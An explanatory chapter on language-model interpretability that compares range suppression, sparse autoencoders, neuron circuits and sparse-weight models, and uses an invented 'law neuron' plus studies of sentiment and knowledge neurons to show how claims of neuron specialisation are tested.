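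The researcher could avoid this by treating legal text with a semicolon, legal text without one, other text with a semicolon, and other text without one as four separate concepts. Legal semicolons would then have their own range around 5, and the researcher could replace those activations with 2 instead of zero. This requires knowing in advance which properties the neuron mixes. It also requires little noise, because two ranges of this width overlap unless their averages are at least five standard deviations apart. In the noisier version of the law neuron, the averages were 2.0 for legal text without a semicolon and 1.5 for semicolons elsewhere, so the standard deviation would have to be 0.1 or less.

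Haider and colleagues tested punctuation, but compared each mark only with other marks. For each concept, they took 500 Wikipedia passages and measured how well Llama predicted a period, question mark or exclamation mark.

| Mark removed | Whole units: drop for the mark | Whole units: drop for other marks | One range: drop for the mark | One range: drop for other marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 94 | 23 | 89 | 9 |
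| Exclamation mark | 38 | 59 | 42 | 18 |
| Period | 83 | 55 | 66 | 14 |

Ranges clearly helped to separate one mark from another, and they also helped with the verb forms "do", "does", "has" and "have". It is still an open question whether they can separate a mark from a topic. The layer would probably matter, since the ranges for different topics overlapped heavily in GPT-2's early layers and began to separate only around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

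With a gated neuron, it makes sense to check the signs of its activations first. If they are positive on legal text and negative on semicolons, the researcher can suppress the activations of one sign and leave the others unchanged, without estimating any activation ranges.

### Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

A single activation can't show how much of it came from law and how much from a semicolon, but the activations of other neurons at the same token may. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the whole layer in this way. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns a vector h of activations into a longer list f of feature activations:

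f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

A decoder then tries to rebuild h from the features:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants. Training minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. The network learns its features without labels.

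Suppose the law neuron's layer has a second neuron that responds only to semicolons, with an activation of 4. (This example rounds the law neuron's 1.95 to 2.) An SAE could separate the law neuron's functions by learning a law feature that points along the law neuron and a semicolon feature with the direction (0.45, 0.89), which involves both neurons.

| Token | Law neuron | Second neuron | Law feature | Semicolon feature |
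|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Semicolon outside legal text | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Semicolon closing a legal clause | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.47 |

The encoder computes the law feature by subtracting half of the second neuron's activation from the law neuron's. On a legal semicolon, this attributes 3 of the law neuron's 5 units to law and the other 2 to the semicolon. Setting the law feature to zero then lowers the law neuron from 5 to 2 and leaves the second neuron at 4. The two range methods could not produce this result.

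The SAE might not learn these two features. On a legal semicolon, their activations add up to 7.47. If the SAE has room for a third feature that points in the direction of the combination (5, 4), it can represent the token with a single activation of 6.40, which reduces the penalty. The law feature would then not activate on legal semicolons, and switching it off would not affect those tokens. Arora and colleagues list this kind of splitting, and the related problem of one feature absorbing cases that belong to another, among the reasons SAE features can be polysemantic.

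### What a sparse autoencoder adds in practice

Fereidouni and colleagues compared suppression by probability on Gemma's own units and on the roughly 65,000 features of an SAE. The table gives the drop for the target concept, then the average drop for the other concepts.

| Labels | Gemma's own units | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 / 5.1 | 58.1 / 27.8 |
| News topics | 35.6 / 0.8 | 62.4 / 2.2 |
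| Emotions | 6.6 / 1.5 | 26.8 / 3.6 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 12.6 / 1.3 | 41.1 / 1.2 |
| Named entities | 9.2 / 1.2 | 54.1 / 3.3 |

The method removed far more of every target when applied to SAE features. Side effects stayed small when the labels were topics, but removing one part of speech lowered the others by almost 28 points. Grammatical categories may be harder to separate than topics, at least in the last layer, where the model is about to choose a word. When the researchers zeroed the chosen SAE features completely, the target and the other parts of speech both fell by 67.6 points, so the features didn't isolate any part of speech.

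They also measured how distinct each unit's activations are for different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For news topics, the average was 0.37 for Gemma's own units and 0.71 for SAE features. The score may overstate the advantage of SAEs, because any feature that fires for only one concept gets a 1, even if it has fired only a few times. A more concrete measure is how many of the most active units the concepts share. In Gemma, about 38 percent of the 80 most active units were common to all four parts of speech. In an SAE with 16,000 features, the figure was still about 18 percent.

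Range suppression can also help with SAE features. Haider and colleagues removed encyclopedia categories from Gemma by zeroing SAE features either entirely or only when their activations fell within the relevant range. Zeroing whole features raised perplexity by 9.5, while zeroing only the ranges raised it by 1.0. The drop for the target category was similar with both methods.

### What remains unresolved about learned features

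An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the missing part can matter. OpenAI reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024) that passing GPT-4's activations through an SAE made it perform like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Researchers often add the error h − ĥ back so that the model works normally. But if the error contains legal information, the model keeps that information even after they remove every legal feature. Arora and colleagues consider these uninterpretable error terms a reason to prefer neurons.

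The penalty causes some of the error. If a feature's true strength on a token is a and no other feature is involved, the loss is smallest when the SAE records a strength of f = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, it would record a strength of 3 as 2.8 and miss any feature weaker than 0.2. Newer designs avoid most of this error by penalizing the number of active features instead of their total strength, but they still leave out features that improve the reconstruction too little to outweigh the penalty.

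The list of features also depends on choices unrelated to the language model. A larger SAE may divide one feature into several, and another run with different starting weights can give a different list. So finding separate features for law and semicolons is weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

A more basic problem is that the usual scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. Automatic descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which token it received, so an SAE can find easily described features that fire on particular words and punctuation marks. A high score for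 a semicolon feature therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything about semicolons, and a researcher should compare it with the score from a copy of the same model with random weights.

SAE features may also ignore the different senses of a word, as Ait Hou and Hwa found.

### Tracing a circuit made of neurons

Researchers often want to know what a mixed neuron contributes to one particular prediction, which doesn't require dividing up its activations first. A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a given behavior. Many researchers have built circuits from SAE features because they believed circuits of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of circuit on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

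They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". In harder pairs, a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each opening, they measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with averages and calculated

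faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m in the intact model − m with everything ablated)

They then ablated the circuit, kept everything else, and calculated the same fraction, which they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the intact model favors the correct verb by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the model without the circuit by 0.4, while ablating everything leaves no preference. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

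Testing every possible circuit would take far too long, so the researchers scored each neuron and kept those with the highest scores. A neuron's score on a pair is

(v − v') × ∂m/∂v

where v is its activation on one opening and v' its activation on the other. The standard way to calculate such scores averages the slope ∂m/∂v over several steps between v' and v. The researchers got better results with a method called RelP, which needs only one step. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for the text in question, so that contributions add up. A gated neuron needs a further correction. Its activation is a product of two sums, and each sum would get credit for the whole product, so RelP halves both shares.

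With the standard scores, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed the gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and roughly 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. The SAEs had an advantage because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra component. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

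This explains why neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons, which had used the coordinates of the MLP output instead of the neurons themselves.

The researchers counted the same neuron at two tokens as two components, so 200 components may involve fewer than 200 distinct neurons. The result also covers simple sentences built from templates. Even a small set of neurons can have many connections that matter. When the researchers added connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

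### What a trace reveals about a mixed neuron

Some neurons in the agreement circuit do quite different things in other texts. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Neuron 13476 in layer 30 is positive at the end of paired names such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. A trace shows the token where such a neuron matters and its sign there, so a researcher can study its role in agreement without first explaining everything else it does.

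Traces can also correct a neuron's description. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of neuron 4140 in layer 17 mentions words for "qualities or categories", which suggests that the neuron responds to meaning. Arora and colleagues read the examples that activate it most strongly and found plural nouns in several languages. This finding fits the neuron's place in the circuit, where it acts on the subject noun and the preposition after it.

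A trace would divide the invented law neuron's effect on a prediction among its inputs. On a semicolon that closes a legal clause, the neuron's activation of 5 raises the logit of "however" by 0.5. The legal feature supplies 3 of the 5 units and the semicolon feature supplies 2, so they contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to the increase, respectively. The researcher would learn that legal text makes this neuron promote "however" more strongly, which neither a list of examples nor the output vector alone would reveal.

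Even with the trace, zeroing the agreement neurons everywhere would also disrupt whatever they do in Spanish or with paired names. Researchers can limit this disruption by changing a neuron only at the token and with the sign that the trace identified.

Sometimes a trace leads to one neuron with a large effect. When Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a neuron in layer 23 helps it name a capital. Changing the strength of this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for more than half of 50 such questions.

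### Training models with cleaner neurons

All these methods work on a finished model. A developer could instead change the model so that training favors neurons with one function. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinear function with

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

where z is the list of all pre-activations in the layer. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest, so neurons with large pre-activations suppress the others. Take four neurons and two signals of equal strength. A signal carried by one neuron, (2, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1.42, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread over all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is about a third as strong. A model that spreads a feature over many neurons therefore loses more of it.

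In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for 60 percent of neurons in these models, compared with 35 percent in ordinary ones, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. But the new function alone made the models worse at predicting text. To fix this, the researchers rescaled the layer's output, which can amplify weak signals again. They found evidence that some features survived as small activations spread over many neurons, where they were harder to find than before. Since people judged each neuron by its strongest activations, the tests would have missed these features.

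A more recent approach restricts the connections between neurons. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced nearly all their weights to be zero, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which a person can follow from beginning to end, closed a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected any quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the string.

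For a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights predicts text less well, and making the model larger makes up only part of the difference. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the billions in the models people use. Finding an interpretable circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show that an ordinary model performs the task the same way.

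Ordinary models may be becoming sparser anyway. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixture-of-experts designs may both have this effect.

### Choosing a method for the task

Learned features are the most useful for describing a neuron because they can suggest functions that nobody thought to look for, whereas range methods need labeled concepts from the start. Researchers without a suitable SAE can sort the neuron's firings into modes instead. The labels from either approach are hypotheses, and researchers can use crossed sentences to test whether they concern meaning or form.

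Zeroing a range usually removes more of a concept than suppressing by probability, so it suits cases where the concept must not survive. Suppressing by probability is better when the rest of the model has to keep working. In most published tests, both methods work better on SAE features than on the model's own units, but part of the concept can remain hidden in the SAE's reconstruction error. If the concept often occurs with a particular punctuation mark or sentence form, researchers should check those combinations separately, because the invented law neuron would pass a test on legal terms but fail on every semicolon in a contract.

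Neurons are now the better starting point for tracing a computation in an existing model. They require no second network and leave no reconstruction error, and their circuits for subject-verb agreement are as small as those of SAE features. Sparse-weight models are better for finding out how a transformer could perform a task, which can suggest what to look for in an ordinary model.

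## Judging a claim that a neuron is specialised

Someone who calls a neuron "specialised for law" could mean that it fires mainly on legal text, that it fires on most legal text, or that the model needs it to write about law. A neuron can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a neuron that fires only on the word "plaintiff" nearly always fires on legal text, but it misses most legal text, and the model might write about law just as well without it.

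The table separates six claims about a neuron and a subject X. The last column shows how each claim can look true of a neuron that responds partly or entirely to form.

| Claim | Evidence needed | How form can make it look true |
|---|---|---|
| It fires mostly for X | A random sample of all its firings, including weak ones, from varied text | In a collection of contracts, even a pure semicolon neuron fires only on legal text |
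| It fires for most cases of X | Cases of X in varied wording, collected without reference to the neuron | If every case contains the word "court", a neuron for that word catches them all |
| Removing it harms X | An ablation with matched controls, and tests of X in several forms | If the legal test consists of long lists with semicolons, losing a punctuation neuron lowers the score |
| Removing it harms little else | Tests of everything else the neuron responds to or promotes | Tests of general knowledge rarely measure punctuation |
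| Driving it produces X | Text generated at activations the neuron normally reaches, compared with text from driving other neurons | Text full of semicolons and "provided that" can look legal without making legal sense |
| All this holds on new text | The same tests on text where X appears without its usual form, and the form without X | New contracts have the same punctuation as old ones |

The two claims about firing are easy to confuse because researchers use "precision" and "recall" for them in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues were grading descriptions, so they used "precision" for the share of cases of X on which the neuron fired. Someone who treats the neuron as a detector of X would call that share "recall". Stating both shares in plain words is safer.

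A change in the text can also change one share without changing the other. In the invented corpus from earlier sections, 110 of the law neuron's 150 firings, or 73 percent, are on legal terms or on semicolons that close a legal clause. If legal text were a tenth as common and other semicolons stayed as frequent, that share would fall to 11 of 51, or 22 percent, though the neuron would still fire on every legal term. A claim that a neuron fires "mostly" for something therefore means little unless the researcher says what text was used to measure it.

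### The sentiment neuron

The best-known specialized unit, the "sentiment neuron", comes from an older kind of language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time and carries forward a running state, on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The sentiment neuron is one of the state's 4,096 coordinates, so it is a unit rather than an MLP neuron. The network learned only to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

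The researchers then trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's final state, and found that one unit followed sentiment closely. A cutoff on that unit alone classified 92.30 percent of IMDB movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. They also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, although some negative ones still contained praise, such as one that began "Great little item."

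Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 that this one unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by deleting the unit from the classifier's inputs and retraining it. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly in four datasets.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
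|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

The sentiment unit is nearly sufficient for classifying reviews, but it isn't necessary, since deleting it lowered the score by at most 0.66 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets did better than the sentiment unit alone on the Stanford sentences. The comparison favours the random sets because they have 100 units rather than one, but it shows that other units also carry plenty of information about sentiment.

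This experiment did not switch the unit off inside the running network, so it can't show what the LSTM would lose when writing or predicting text. Retraining the classifier also lets it use other units. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports an ablation in which the classifier was not retrained. In three large language models, removing one direction for positive and negative feeling lowered accuracy on sentiment by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions of the same size lowered it by at most 0.88. A direction combines many coordinates, so this result doesn't show the effect of removing a single neuron. The choice of classifier matters because a fixed one can lose accuracy even when the information is still present in a form that a retrained one could use.

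The sentiment results also show how an effect of position can be mistaken for an effect of meaning. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford dataset. Accuracy with the full final state dropped from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, close to chance. With the state averaged over the whole sentence, accuracy was still 89.13 percent. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one added word but not with ten. So the final state largely reflects the sentiment of whatever came last, which in an ordinary test usually agrees with the sentiment of the whole. This test used all the units together, but the sentiment unit probably has the same weakness, since Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment.

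The evidence is weaker on new kinds of text. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, that the model performs worse the less a text resembles a review. Even on Yelp reviews of businesses, the full set of units reached 95.22 percent accuracy, slightly below a simple classifier based on short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model had learned little from product reviews about things like hospitality and atmosphere. Donnelly and Roegiest found a sentiment unit in their own copy of the model, with the sign reversed, so the original unit was not a fluke.

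"In reviews, this unit follows sentiment and can steer it" is therefore a fair summary. "The model stores sentiment in this unit" is not.

### Knowledge neurons

The claim that particular neurons store particular facts has had more influence on how people edit models. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tested whether a model knew a fact by giving it a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They then scored each MLP neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. If a is the neuron's normal activation and P(v) is that probability when the neuron's activation is v, the score is

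α = a ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ

The method raises a neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the effects on the answer. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across many prompts for the same fact and argued that a fact depends on only two to five neurons, usually in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less probable and had little effect on the probabilities of other words.

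Part of this result follows from the method. The integral equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability when the neuron's activation is set to zero, so zeroing a high-scoring neuron must lower the probability on the prompts used to choose it. The more informative findings are that so few neurons matter and that other words are mostly unaffected.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested whether the same method would find neurons for something that isn't a fact. They used BERT and a set of BLiMP sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which the model has to choose between "those" and "that". The noun took the place of Ireland and the determiner that of Dublin. The dataset contains 283 determiner-noun pairs, and the researchers put each one into 1,000 sentences. They kept neurons that scored at least 20 percent of the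 maximum on at least 70 percent of the prompts, then raised or lowered the 70 percent threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remained.

The method selected one neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and another for 93 percent of combinations with "this" and 75 percent of combinations with "that". It never selected either neuron for the opposite grammatical number.

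Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less probable and most singular ones more probable, with little effect on words that go with either. The search for the neuron had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those", so its role extended beyond the words used to find it. By the standards that Dai and colleagues applied to facts, the search had succeeded in finding a neuron for grammatical number. The neurons for agreement and for facts were also in the same layers and were about equally easy to identify. The final share of prompts was between 62 and 78 percent for six agreement contrasts and between 52 and 81 percent for six kinds of fact.

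But editing the neurons that Niu and colleagues had found seldom changed which determiner BERT rated as more likely. The table shows how often this was the correct determiner before and after the edits.

| Sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 94.8% |
| With irregular nouns | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| With an adjective before the noun | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| With an adjective and an irregular noun | 97.4% | 95.4% |

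This kind of edit often failed on facts too. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which it produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge. Their evidence shows that Dai and colleagues' method finds influential neurons for whatever word a researcher asks about, so finding some for "Dublin" is weak evidence of a special store of facts. Such a neuron might promote the word "Dublin" wherever it fits, as the "John" neuron in Llama promotes "John" for two unrelated subjects. The evidence doesn't show that Dai and colleagues' neurons are grammatical, though. The small changes in accuracy are harder to interpret, because other neurons may have compensated, or the model may have been so confident that the right answer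 stayed ahead even after a large drop in its probability.

It is also unclear whether the plural neuron tracks grammatical number. When Niu and colleagues set it to zero, "scattered" became less probable too, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. They attribute this to word frequencies, since "scattered" usually comes before a plural noun. Alternatively, the neuron may respond partly to the idea of more than one thing. Words like "scissors" and "furniture" could help distinguish grammar from meaning. "These scissors" is grammatically plural but can mean one object, and "this furniture" is singular but can mean many. If the neuron raises the probability of "these" as much before "scissors" as before "horses", grammar is the better explanation.

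Rewording a fact is a similar test of whether an edit applies to the fact's meaning. Niu and colleagues tried this with ROME, a method that changes MLP weights instead of switching off neurons. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", the model still recommended a dentist. After another edit, it named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Neither edit carried over to the new wording, so someone who tested only the original sentence would have concluded that the model's knowledge had changed.

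A neuron can contribute to a fact without storing it. Shone and Dunlap found this in Llama, where facts usually depended on many neurons for related concepts.

### Selective units and important units

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. According to Kryvosheieva and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) likewise selected the units in language models that best distinguished these two kinds of text, and found that ablating them reduced performance on language more than ablating an equal number of other units. This is evidence that the selected units matter for language, and it is much stronger than the evidence from ablating those units alone.

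The label "language-selective" is very broad when it rests on comparing sentences with lists of made-up words, because the two differ in meaning, grammar and word familiarity all at once. A unit could pass this test by responding to real words in any order, to grammar, or to a particular topic. A crossed design would add sentences with scrambled words and grammatical sentences made of invented words. It is also hard to show that removing such units harms little besides language, because a language model receives even arithmetic problems as text.

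The choice of comparison units also matters. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adapts the approach to reasoning about other people's beliefs and to mathematics, and compares the selected units with both random units and the units least active during the task. Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked the selection itself by taking only correct sentences, labeling a random half "ungrammatical", and looking for units that distinguished the two halves. Units selected this way from separate sets of sentences overlapped by only 1.03 percent, so the large overlap for real grammatical contrasts did not come from a few units that always have large values.

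A neuron can respond reliably to something without being important to the network. Morcos and colleagues reported in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a unit's selectivity for one class in an image classifier was a poor predictor of its importance to the network's performance. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly scrambled ones, and found that those that did better on new images depended less on any single direction. Batch normalization, a common training technique that also discourages such dependence, made individual units less selective.

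Later studies of language models partly agree. Across BLiMP's 67 contrasts, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant link between how consistently a contrast picked out the same units and how much ablating those units hurt performance. However, they report that Duan and colleagues (2025) found that ablating units highly selective for one point of grammar raised perplexity on correct sentences. In GPT-2, ablating the sense-selective neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa identified also had more specific effects than ablating sense-blind ones, although the evidence was strong for only one of the two groups.

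Removing neurons chosen for their contribution to the output tends to matter, as it did for Saki Norouzi and colleagues, but this is partly because of how the neurons were chosen. Kong and colleagues' double dissociation is still the best evidence of a specialised role in grammar, because they did not use grammar to select neurons.

### What practical use can show

A neuron may be useful without being specialized in every sense. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text and steer behavior. Either an agent based on Claude or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions, and readings of their output vectors. Neither method used training on labeled examples.

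The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A neuron that responded only to words such as "bomb" should do about as well as a keyword search, so the better result suggests that many of the chosen neurons respond to more than particular words. They might also respond to style, such as the format of step-by-step instructions. Testing them on harmless recipes and repair manuals in the same format would help show whether they do.

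Adding the neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. This supports the claim that activating a neuron can produce the behaviour it is said to specialise in. It doesn't show that the model needs these neurons, or that they do nothing else. A developer can accept a second role in a neuron used to flag harmful text if false alarms are rare enough, but not in a neuron they plan to delete, because deleting it removes the second role too.

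### A verdict on the law neuron

The invented law neuron passes some of these tests and fails others. Each unit of activation raises the logit of "court" by 0.2 and that of "however" by 0.1. The calculations below use the same assumptions as the earlier ablation plan.

| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It fires mostly for law | 110 of 150 firings in the mixed corpus | True for that corpus |
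| It fires for most cases of law | It fires on every legal term, but not on ordinary words in legal text | True for legal terms, false for legal text as a whole |
| Removing it harms law | When "court" follows a legal term, the loss rises by 0.51 nats | True for predicting "court"; other legal abilities remain untested |
| Removing it harms little else | When "however" follows a semicolon outside legal text, the loss rises by 0.18 nats | False |
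| Driving it produces law | At an activation of 5, the odds of "court" rise 2.7-fold and those of "however" 1.6-fold | It promotes a legal word, which may or may not lead to legal text |
| All this holds on new text | In recipes, it fires only on semicolons | False |

A careless experiment could lead to the opposite conclusion about whether zeroing the neuron harms other abilities. Predictions in legal text account for 97 percent of the total rise in loss after zeroing, which makes the damage look almost entirely confined to legal text.

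Setting the neuron's activation too high would also hide its second role. At an activation of 50, ten times its normal maximum, the neuron would raise "court" by 10 logits and "however" by 5. The larger increase for "court" would leave little probability for "however", so the neuron would seem to promote only legal words.

"Specialized for law" therefore claims too much. If the researcher has run only the firing test and the ablation, an accurate report could read:

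> In 10,000 tokens of mixed text, this neuron fired on legal terms and on semicolons. Of its 150 firings, 110 were in legal text. Setting the neuron to zero raised the loss on "court" after legal terms by 0.51 nats, and on "however" after semicolons outside legal text by 0.18 nats. We have not tested the neuron on other text or measured its effect on other legal tasks.
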